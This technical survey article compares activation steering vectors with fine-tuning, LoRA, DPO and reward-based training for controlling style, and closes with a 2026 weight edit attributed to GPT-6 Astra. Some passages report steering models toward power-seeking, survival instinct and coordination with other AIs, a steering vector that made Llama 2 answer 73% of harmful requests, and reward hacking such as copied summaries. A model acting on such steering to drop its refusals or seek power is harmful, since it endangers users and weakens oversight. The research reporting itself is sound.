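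The choice of layers mattered much more for computed vectors than for the others. On the validation set, with λ = 1, steering at layers 18 to 20 gave a style accuracy of 36.0%, while steering at all 36 layers gave 2.5%. The predicted vectors worked at all 36 layers because training had adjusted their lengths together. Popp and colleagues attribute the collapse to the added vectors accumulating, each about a third as long as the activation. However, they didn't lower λ when steering more layers. Diallo and colleagues found that a λ of about 0.15 was right for steering every layer, so the collapse at λ = 1 doesn't show that computed vectors must fail when every layer is steered.

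The study also found that using the model's own neutral abstracts as the contrast set gave 36.0%, while contrasting each author with all the others, as Konen and colleagues do, gave 34.0%. The difference is only four abstracts, but it is in the expected direction, since the neutral abstracts cover the same topics as the author's.

These results come from one small model and one field, where formal conventions limit personal style. Novelists or bloggers should be easier to tell apart.

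### AxBench and what has changed since

AxBench, the January 2025 benchmark on which trained vectors did so much better than computed ones, also included fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each concept on 72 example answers. LoReFT, one of the methods they tested, trains a low-rank change to the activations instead of the weights. These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 2:

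| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |

Prompting came first, fine-tuning second and computed vectors far behind, even though the procedure slightly favoured steering. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths using half of the test instructions and reported the score on the other half. The prompts and adapters had no such setting to tune.

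The benchmark is a poor guide to style, though, because its concepts come from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Wu and colleagues say that these descriptions lean towards individual tokens and miss higher-level abstractions, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises them as often fine-grained and not organised by domain. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, add that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because the model was trained to follow instructions. That may be unfair to steering as a research field, but users who can write an instruction still benefit from that training.

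Since then, trained methods have overtaken prompting on the same benchmark. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found that it shifts some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. They then trained vectors to imitate those shifts. In one version the strength is constant. In the other, the program computes it for each token as

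strength = α · max(0, a·w + b)

where a is the token's activation, training determines w and b, and the user sets α. These are the scores with Gemma 2 models, where any single-layer method steers at layer 20:

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
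| Imitated prompt, constant strength, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Imitated prompt, variable strength, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Even the constant vectors roughly match the prompt and beat LoRA on the larger model. The variable-strength version beats the prompt because its answers express the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they also stray noticeably further from the question.

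Computed vectors have improved as well. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, clean the mean difference without any gradient training. Their method starts from the target average minus the mean of all the class averages, then removes directions in which the other classes vary more than the target does. For each class c, let S_c be the average of (a − m)(a − m)ᵀ over its texts, where m is the mean of the class averages. This matrix records how far the texts lie from m in each direction. The program computes

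M = S_target − r · (average S_c of the other classes)

and finds the k eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions in which the target texts lie far from m and the others lie close to it. The steering vector is the part of the original difference that lies along them. The number r sets how heavily to penalise variation in the other classes.

On ten AxBench concepts, the researchers deliberately took about 90% of the texts from one topic. The uncleaned vector's score fell by 46% and the cleaned vector's by only 12%, although the method had no topic labels. This is encouraging for style collections, where topics are often unbalanced.

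In their main AxBench test with Gemma 2 9B, the difference of means scored 0.48, the cleaned vector 0.84 and a short prompt 1.03. On emotions, which are closer to style, the order was different:

| Method | Gemma 2 9B, emotion | Qwen3 8B, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.2 | 19.7 |
| Prompt | 76.7 | 66.3 |
| Difference of means | 78.9 | 61.9 |
| Cleaned vector | 89.4 | 80.1 |

The scores run from 0 to 100, and each is the highest a method reached while keeping fluency and relevance above 85%. The AxBench scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the judge and set-up were different. Xenos and colleagues also tuned k and r separately for each concept, although fixed values of k = 32 and r = 1 still gave 88.7 for emotion on Gemma. They didn't test LoRA or full fine-tuning, so it remains unclear whether the cleaned vectors perform as well as adapters.

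### When there are only ten examples

Adapters have many numbers to train and so tend to suffer when examples are scarce. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, combine a computed direction with a small amount of training. Their method, CLAS, changes the activation at every layer to

â = a + (c·a + c₀)d

The direction d comes from recorded activations, and gradient training finds only c and c₀, which set the strength for each token. This is equivalent to a rank-1 adapter plus a constant term, with the output direction fixed before training.

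The researchers compared CLAS with steering at a constant strength, LoRA, and a form of ReFT, which trains a low-rank change to the activations. All the methods used rank 1 and ten example answers per task. The table shows the average accuracy over ten tasks.

| Model | Constant strength | ReFT | LoRA | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 65.1 | 62.4 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 | 76.8 | 78.8 | 86.3 |
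| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 73.7 | 82.9 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 84.9 | 77.9 | 88.4 |

CLAS was the most accurate method on all but the smallest model. But to find d, the steering methods also used 50 to 200 labeled prompts that LoRA and ReFT didn't use. Labels are easier to produce than full example answers, so being able to use them is a real advantage of steering, but the methods didn't learn from equal data.

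The directions in this table came from a more elaborate classifier than the mean difference. When Hsu and colleagues used the mean difference instead, CLAS still beat constant strength on every model, by 1.6 to 13.2 points averaged over all 11 tasks.

For style, the individual tasks are more informative than the average:

| Task | CLAS | Constant strength |
|---|---|---|
| Overly complex vocabulary | 77.0 | 81.8 |
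| Positive sentiment | 87.5 | 86.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 76.0 | 42.0 |
| Translation into Chinese or French | 65.0 | 43.3 |
| Avoiding repetition | 93.8 | 58.5 |

A constant strength was enough for complex vocabulary and positive sentiment but fell far behind on reasoning and translation. This makes sense if a style applies to nearly the whole answer, while a translation needs a different change at each word. Varying the strength can still help when only part of an answer should have a style. In one example, CLAS made one field of a structured answer positive and another negative, and left a third field, copied from the input, unchanged.

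Training c with gradients was also faster than searching for a good constant strength without them. On Llama 3.1 8B, training took 195 seconds, while the search took 3,910 because it has to generate and judge whole answers.

By training the steering strength, CLAS can evidently make up considerably for a poor direction. With random directions on Llama 3.1 8B, CLAS reached 61% to 63% across the 11 tasks, while constant-strength steering reached 24% to 25%.

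The computed directions can also detect concepts. On Llama 3.1 8B, they identified whether a prompt contained the relevant concept with 95% accuracy, averaged across layers. LoRA's directions averaged 72%, little better than the 67% for random directions. An operator could therefore use a computed vector to check whether texts have a style as well as to produce it.

### Steering a model that is already fine-tuned

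Users can combine the two methods. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to choose multiple-choice answers that showed a given behaviour, then steered it towards the same behaviour. They used GPT-4 to rate how strongly the model's free-form answers showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Neither | Steering | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
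| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

Steering added to the effect of fine-tuning for three of the seven behaviours: corrigibility, hallucination and the preference for immediate reward. It could also strengthen the effect of fine-tuning against them. For refusal, steering undid the effect of fine-tuning and left the score slightly below the original model's.

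Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions failed to make the model's free-form answers more sycophantic, while steering alone did make them more sycophantic. Fine-tuning may have taught the model which letter to choose without changing how it writes. The same could happen if someone fine-tuned a model on questions about a style instead of texts written in it.

The researchers used one set of training settings and acknowledge that steering would add less to a better fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning took 10 minutes on two graphics cards, while computing the vector took less than 5 minutes on one. At this scale, the time and hardware required are unlikely to determine which method to use.

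### Storage and speed with many users

The resources each method needs matter more when a service has many users with their own styles. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced StyleVector, a method for this situation. For each text a user has written, GPT-3.5 writes a generic response to the same request. The program records Llama 2 7B's activations at the last token of both texts, subtracts the generic response's activations from those of the user's text, and averages the differences.

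The researchers compared this with training a rank-8 LoRA for each user, and with retrieval, which finds two of the user's most relevant past texts and adds them to the prompt. These are the costs for writing abstracts:

| | StyleVector | LoRA per user | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation per user | 27 s | 132 s | 0.6 s |
| Time for one answer | 15.6 s | 22.6 s | 18.9 s |
| Time for five answers | 79 s | 95 s | 97 s |
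| Storage per user | 0.01 MB | 17 MB | 0.35 MB |

For a million users, the vectors would take up 10 gigabytes and the adapters 17 terabytes. This ratio of 1,700 somewhat overstates the vectors' advantage. A rank-8 LoRA on two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers has 1,024 times as many numbers as one vector, and it takes up 17 MB only if each number is stored in 32 bits. Steering several layers narrows the gap further. Someone with only a dozen styles could easily store 17 MB for each.

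Judging from the times for one and five answers, loading the LoRA and merging it into the model took about 4.5 seconds. A merged LoRA adds no computation, so the remaining difference of about 2 seconds per answer must come from something else, such as answer length.

StyleVector scored higher than a per-user LoRA on all six writing tasks by ROUGE-L, a standard measure of how much wording the output shares with the user's real text. For paraphrased tweets, the score was 0.283 for StyleVector, 0.234 for LoRA and 0.251 with no personalisation. For abstracts, the three were almost equal, at 0.206, 0.204 and 0.206. ROUGE-L rewards matching content as well as style, so a higher score is weak evidence that the output imitates the user's style. LoRA did worse than no personalisation on three tasks, which suggests that a single user's texts often weren't enough to train it well.

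One vector per user may be too coarse, because most people write emails and reviews differently. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) computes several style vectors, each from a cluster of examples, and stores them for use at run time. *FleetPilot* (2026) uses the current query to retrieve steering directions from the user's past queries. These methods need more storage than a single vector and an extra step to choose which vector to use, but they let the style depend on the task.

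### Switching, scaling and undoing

A server usually processes requests from several users together in a batch, and it can steer each request differently by adding a different vector to its activations. A LoRA adapter merged into the model's weights affects the whole batch, while separate adapters need extra matrix multiplications for each user. However, LoRA has better software support. Common serving programs such as vLLM can apply different LoRA adapters within a batch, whereas steering often requires a custom hook or a special framework such as *EasySteer*.

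A vector's strength is easy to adjust and can be negative. When Zhang and colleagues gave their vectors a negative strength, the output moved away from the user's style and scored below the unpersonalised model's. LoRA's strength can be adjusted in a similar way, by multiplying BAx by any number. But ordinary training uses only one value of this multiplier, so there is less reason to expect sensible results at other values.

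Reversibility, sometimes listed as an advantage of steering, is an advantage over full fine-tuning but not over a LoRA kept separate from the model. Switching off either the steering vector or the LoRA restores the original model exactly, while undoing full fine-tuning requires a copy of the old weights.

Vectors and adapters are both made for a particular set of weights, so they may need replacing when the model is updated. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors computed on the base version of Llama 2 also steered the chat version, especially at layers 10 to 15. A vector may therefore still work after the same model is trained further. This is mostly a convenience, because recomputing a vector takes little time, whereas retraining thousands of adapters would be expensive.

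### New knowledge and skills

A computed vector has a few thousand entries and comes from activations that the model already produces. It can make the model use something it has already learned, but it is too small to hold a new body of facts or a long procedure. If a company wants answers that follow its house style and mention its current products, a vector can supply at most the style, and the product details have to come from the prompt or from fine-tuning.

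Formatting rules show the limit well because they require different actions at different points in the text. Heyman and Vandeputte tested 12 types of format instruction on four models without giving the models the instructions. With a trained vector applied at constant strength at one layer, the models followed 11% to 19% of the instructions, compared with 7% to 12% without steering. Letting the strength vary by token raised this to 55% to 66%. The researchers didn't tune the strength, so the constant vector could probably do somewhat better. Some instructions also specify a number, such as how many sections to write, and one vector for "several sections" can't distinguish two from three.

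Many features of a personal style fall between vocabulary and such rules. A constant vector can make semicolons more common, and the model's later layers will place them grammatically. The vector would be less effective at reproducing an author's habit of ending every third paragraph with a question, because the right change depends on the preceding text. An adapter can learn to respond to that context if it has enough training examples.

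## How do computed vectors compare with reward-based training?

Fine-tuning and adapters usually use example texts. Reward-based training uses judgements of answers, so it can target qualities that people find easier to recognise than to demonstrate. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison, for style, between difference-of-means vectors and a language model trained by sampling answers and scoring them. The closest studies compare steering with training on pairs of answers, and their results differ on which works better.

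### Training on scores

An early experiment with this kind of training was about style. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive way. The procedure had three steps:

1. The model wrote four continuations of each passage, and a person picked the best.
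2. The researchers trained a reward model, a second network that gives each text a score r, to predict these choices.
3. The model wrote 2 million continuations of 24 tokens each. The reward model scored them, and gradient training changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring continuations more likely.

With nothing to hold it back, the third step would drift towards incoherent text that the reward model happens to overrate. The program therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

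R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here x is the passage, y the continuation, π the model in training and ρ the original model. The people in this experiment judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Choosing β means balancing style against quality, much like choosing λ for a steering vector.

The model that maximises the average of R has a simple form:

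π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the original model gives a plain answer 80% of the time and a cheerful one 20% of the time, and the plain answer earns a reward of 0 and the cheerful one a reward of 1. The best model gives the cheerful answer 40% of the time if β = 1, 65% if β = 0.5 and almost always if β = 0.1. An answer that the original model would never give still has a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

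After a model was trained on 5,000 human choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88% of comparisons for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 choices didn't help. People also preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time to one trained on scores from a sentiment classifier for product reviews. This is another reason not to rely on a classifier alone when judging a style vector.

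### Training on pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a reward model nor new samples during training. Rearranging the formula for the best model gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Let y⁺ be the answer that people preferred and y⁻ the other one. If the probability of preferring y⁺ is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), the loss for one pair is

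−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / ρ(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / ρ(y⁻ | x)] )

Gradient training lowers this loss by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

The preferred and rejected answers collected for DPO can also serve as matched pairs for computing a steering vector, so a user who already has them can try the difference of means with almost no extra work.

### What a score can ask for

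A reward can depend on the whole answer, such as whether a sum is correct or a story has a satisfying ending, and it can balance several aims. In Braun and colleagues' summaries, for example, raising the steering strength λ from 0.5 to 1.5 left simplicity at 0.94 but lowered faithfulness from 0.91 to 0.84. A reward of simplicity plus twice the faithfulness would fall from 2.76 to 2.62, so training would favour the more faithful summaries. Computing a vector as a difference of means doesn't account for such trade-offs, so the user can only measure the loss in quality afterwards and lower λ.

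However, using labelled texts takes much less computation. The 2 million continuations in the GPT-2 experiment total 48 million generated tokens, 240 times as many as in 2,000 labelled texts of 100 tokens each. The program also has to train on the continuations.

Reward-based training can also teach a model to exploit flaws in the reward. Ziegler and colleagues asked their labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but not copied ones, and the trained models mostly copied whole sentences. The labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones.

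OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar problem with a style. ChatGPT had a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward meant to encourage it tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet during training, mentions of the creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered such words out of the training data.

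A computed vector can also pick up a verbal tic if the tic is common in the labelled texts. But averaging activations, unlike reward-based training, doesn't search for whatever raises a score, and the tic disappears when the user switches the vector off.

### Steering against preference training

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing comparison. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards several emotions. They had GPT-4o label the emotion in the model's free-form answers, and also asked the model to choose its current emotion from a list. The table shows representative results for each type of method.

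| Method | Answers with the target emotion | Correct self-reports | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Difference of means, two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The computed vector beat DPO on both measures of emotion, with equal coherence and slightly worse fluency. However, the vector came from GoEmotions, while DPO used a different collection of labelled posts. DPO was also erratic as training went on, so it might have matched the vector with a better set-up. For extraversion, DPO did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but much less well on tests of what the model wrote.

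*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result, using a more elaborate procedure. The researchers gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones. For each persona, a larger model answered prompts in character and the smaller model answered the same prompts normally. DPO then trained the smaller model to prefer the in-character answers. Finally, the smaller model wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in its new persona and was trained on those too.

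A judge found the trained model's answers more coherent than steered ones in 78% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, 94% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 82% for Gemma 3 4B. When told to drop any role-play, the trained models also kept their personas better on average than the steered ones. Steered personas held up fairly well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

The coherence scores probably make the training look better than it was. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the in-character answers, so it may have favoured its own style. Maiya and colleagues also found the steering strength hard to tune, and their example of a steered sarcastic answer breaks down into long hyphenated strings of capitals. A lower strength might have prevented the breakdown.

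The two studies may disagree mainly because they used different training data. A pair of answers to the same prompt, one in character and one not, isolates the desired change far more clearly than posts collected from the internet. Neither study tested training on sampled and scored answers.

### A vector trained on preferences

A program can also use preferences to train a steering vector instead of the model's weights, as in RePS. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, adapted DPO for this purpose. Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), minimises

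−log σ( dβ log [π(y⁺ | x, dv) / π(y⁺ | x)] − dβ log [π(y⁻ | x, dv) / π(y⁻ | x)] )

where v is the vector and π(y | x, dv) is the probability of an answer when the program adds dv. At each step, d is randomly 1 or −1. When d = 1, training makes the wanted answer more likely. When d = −1, the program subtracts the vector, and training makes the other answer more likely. The same vector therefore learns to work in both directions.

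Cao and colleagues wanted to fix a problem with vectors computed from activations at the answer letters of multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether to keep buried gold secret. Llama 2 wrote that it could not recommend this, even with the letter for "yes" already filled in and the computed vector added. The activation at the letter evidently didn't represent what the model would write next.

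On Llama 2 7B Chat, BiPO gave a wider range of control over four personas than two kinds of computed vector did. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4 rated the model's power-seeking 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the BiPO vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. The methods differed most on harmful requests, where the model answered 73% with the BiPO vector and none with either computed vector. The four persona vectors changed accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most half a percentage point.

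BiPO's later results were less encouraging, at only 0.17 to 0.22 out of 2 on AxBench. Wu and colleagues suspect that its comparison with the unsteered model keeps the steered model close to its usual answers. The unsteered model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, so the vector has to change the model's behavior a lot. RePS drops this comparison.

A forum post co-written by Mark Kurzeja reports similarly disappointing results with Google's Gemini 1.5. Preference-trained vectors at first raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10%, but after a model update they no longer beat the stronger results from prompting, and the project ended.

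### A vector trained on rewards

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained vectors on rewards instead. They added one vector at the end of every layer and left the model's weights unchanged. The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and a checker gave a solution a reward of 1 if it contained the correct answer in a box and 0 otherwise. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, they trained 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 numbers.

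These are the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on problems from the same set:

| Model | Before | All weights | LoRA | Vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6% | 78.9% | 76.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 29.3% | 86.5% | 85.4% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 76.5% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

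The vectors achieved 88% to 100% of the gain from training all the weights, and 80% to 116% on the harder MATH problems. Sinii and colleagues conclude that reward-based training mostly amplifies reasoning that the model can already do. Part of the gain may come from learning to put the answer in a box, which is closer to learning a style than to learning mathematics. A model that solves a problem but doesn't box its answer gets no reward. The first and third models scored below 2% before training, which suggests that they often failed in this way.

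In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested more tasks, including science questions, programming and following instructions. They first trained a model with rewards, then trained one vector per layer to make the original model imitate it. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from reward-based training. The vectors did much worse when the model to imitate hadn't been through reward-based training, and some runs collapsed. The further that model's answers were from the original model's, the more the correction had to depend on the input.

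Fixed vectors also worked poorly near the end of the network, where few layers remain to turn the same shift into different effects on different tokens. Cai and colleagues improved the results at all four late layers they tried by letting the vector's strength vary with the token.

Steering vectors can also help with reward-based training. Many current methods sample a group of answers to one prompt and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) therefore studies adding steering vectors during training so that they influence the weight updates.

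### Constant shifts in image and video models

The most detailed measurements come from diffusion transformers that generate images and video. These models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, predicting at each step how the picture should change. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* examines eight such models that others had already trained with rewards, and measures how much of each model's gain a set of constant vectors could reproduce.

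The researchers added the vectors to the original model and used gradients to minimise the squared distance between its predictions and those of the reward-trained model. The loss did not include a reward. The vectors could differ between layers, between text and image tokens, and between early and late steps, but they were the same for every prompt. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors had 0.29 million numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million for the LoRA they replaced.

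For comparison, the researchers also computed vectors without training, by subtracting the original model's average activation from the reward-trained model's. The last two columns show how much of the reward gain each kind of vector recovered.

| Model | What the reward measured | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Human preference | 61% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, trained without a penalty | Human preference | 71% | 95% |
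| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Correct written text | 22% | 94% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Correct objects and layout | 12% | 96% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 65% | 90% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79% | 96% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference | 59% | 112% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Rule-based checks | 61% | 90% |

The averaged vectors failed for different reasons. For the first model in the table, they pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short, and lengthening them raised the recovery from 61% to 79%. For written text, they pointed in the wrong direction, and the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to them kept 96% of the fitted vectors' effect. Someone who had only the averaged vectors could correct their length by raising λ but could not correct their direction.

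The same vectors can improve the lettering in one picture and the composition of another because the rest of the model responds to the prompt. In Stable Diffusion, most of the effect passed through the attention from image tokens to text tokens. When the researchers gave the image tokens unsteered text information, only 21% of the gain in written text and 11% of the gain in preference remained.

The researchers then trained vectors directly on the rewards, starting from zero. These vectors reached 104% of the original gain for human preference and 105% for written text. In a small study with 25 people, images made with these vectors did about as well as those from the reward-trained models, winning 52% of comparisons.

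Constant vectors were less successful at reproducing supervised fine-tuning that taught a model to draw a new subject. They recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness for six fictional people and 73% to 95% for four other subjects. A LoRA with the same number of parameters did better on this task, though it had shown no clear advantage on the reward-trained models.

These results don't apply directly to computed style vectors. Fitting the vectors required a reward-trained model to match, and even the averaged ones came from two versions of a model, not from labelled texts. A familiar style is probably more like the reward-trained cases than like a new face, because the model can already write in it. If so, a constant vector could reproduce most of the effect of training with a style reward, but averaging might not produce that vector.

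## Can a vector be written into the weights, and can training be read as a vector?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while steering normally leaves them unchanged. But a user can store a constant steering vector in the weights and get exactly the same text that steering would produce. Part of the effect of fine-tuning also amounts to adding a vector.

### A constant vector is a bias

The feedforward block ends by multiplying its inner values h by a matrix W. Some models then add a bias b, a fixed list of numbers that doesn't depend on the text. If a program adds a steering vector to the result, the block's output is

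(Wh + b) + λv = Wh + (b + λv)

The right-hand side is an ordinary block with a different bias, so the user can add the vector to the bias once and save the model instead of adding it in a hook. In the earlier worked example, λv was (1, −0.2, 0), so a bias of (0.5, 0, 0.1) would become (1.5, −0.2, 0.1). If the model has no bias here, as in many recent models, the user adds one equal to λv. This is why Sinii and colleagues describe training one vector per layer as "bias-only adaptation".

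Writing a steering vector into a bias is equivalent to adding it while the model runs only if the same vector is added at every token, including those of the prompt. A bias can't reproduce activation addition, which adds different vectors at different positions. In models that normalise a block's output before adding it to the residual stream, the bias also has to come after the normalisation.

A model with the vector in its bias runs without special steering software, but the user can no longer adjust the steering strength or steer only some requests in a batch. Subtracting λv from the bias restores the original model, apart from rounding errors.

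### Pushes that depend on the input

Some kinds of steering add a different amount for each input, and these correspond to changes in W. Suppose the user wants to remove a direction u, of length 1, from the block's output. Ignoring the bias, the program subtracts the part of Wh that lies along u:

Wh − (u·Wh)u = (W − uuᵀW)h

So the user can make the change once, by subtracting uuᵀW from W. Subtracting αuuᵀW instead reverses the part along u if α is greater than 1. At α = 6, for example, that part is multiplied by −5.

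Let u = (1, 0), and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). For h = (1, 1), the original output is (3, 3). It becomes (0, 3) at α = 1 and (−15, 3) at α = 6. For h = (1, −2), the output is (0, −6) for every α, because the original output has no component along u.

More generally, a program can add (s·h)u, where the vector s determines how strongly each input gets pushed along u. This is the same as merging a rank-1 LoRA, usᵀ, into the weights W.

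| Steering | Equivalent change to the weights |
|---|---|
| Add λv at every token | Add λv to the bias |
| Remove u from the block's output | Subtract uuᵀW from W |
| Add (s·h)u | Add usᵀ to W |

Editing one matrix changes only what that block adds to the residual stream, so anything earlier layers added along u stays there. Removing u from the stream entirely would require making the same edit to the embeddings and to every matrix that writes to the stream.

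### GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) used this kind of weight change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the math performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, without gradient training. Before the change, Qwen often got stuck repeating the same few lines, and 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, which raised the score from 7.9% to 48.1% and cut the share of answers that hit the limit to 33.1%.

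Takehi and colleagues present this as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write weights. Wang and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, argue that Astra behaved more like a clever researcher, combining known steering techniques with synthetic data. The prompt had also mentioned looping as a possible problem. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes the procedure in detail:

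1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of the same reasoning.
2. It ran all eight through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer. It subtracted the average for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gave the direction u.
3. It edited the feedforward output matrices of layers 15 and 19 to push the stream away from u.

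The first two steps are a difference of means with matched content. For the third, it helps to write the block's output as a sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by one of the 3,584 inner values:

Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₃₅₈₄w₃₅₈₄

Each column points partly along u, and Astra replaced the chosen columns with

wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

The final edit used α = 6 on the 64 columns in each layer that added the most u in looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed about 131,000 numbers in total. At each token, the edited block adds an extra (s·h)u, where sⱼ is −α(u·wⱼ) for an edited column and zero for the rest.

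Wang and colleagues therefore call the edit context-dependent steering. The direction is fixed, but the strength depends linearly on the activations at each token. If Astra had edited every column, the strength would be −α times the component of the block's output along u. A block that added nothing along u would then receive no correction, and the edit would counteract any output that already pointed away from repetition.

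Astra found the columns and α by trial and error on practice problems:

| Columns edited in layers 15 and 19 | α | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 9% |
| All | 1 | 33% |
| All | 2 | 43% |
| All | 3 | 48% |
| 64 in each layer | 6 | 55% |

Each row comes from a fresh batch of problems, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. But replacing u with a random direction gave only 12.5%, so the gain depends on u and not just on disturbing these layers.

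As with ordinary steering vectors, finding good settings took far longer than computing the direction. Barry reports that Astra needed 15 minutes to compute u and about 8 hours to decide which columns to change and by how much. The whole attempt took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to come back (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*).

### Better ways to set the strength

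When the edit is written as (s·h)u, s does not have to come from the columns of W. Wang and colleagues kept Astra's direction and trained s, which they call a "sensing vector", and this improved the edit further. CLAS similarly trains a steering strength for each token.

Barry found s without training, by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which both the goal and the conditions are linear. From Qwen's own answers, he took tokens deep inside a loop and tokens well before any loop. The program looks for the s with the smallest sum of absolute values that meets two conditions:

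s·h ≤ −δ for looping tokens

|s·h| ≤ ε for productive tokens

The first requires a push of at least δ away from looping, and the second keeps productive text almost unchanged. In practice, no s satisfies every condition, so the optimisation penalises violations. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries to exactly zero, which also selects the columns. Barry kept eight columns per layer, and each solution took about a minute to compute.

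| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Following instructions | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's answers | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

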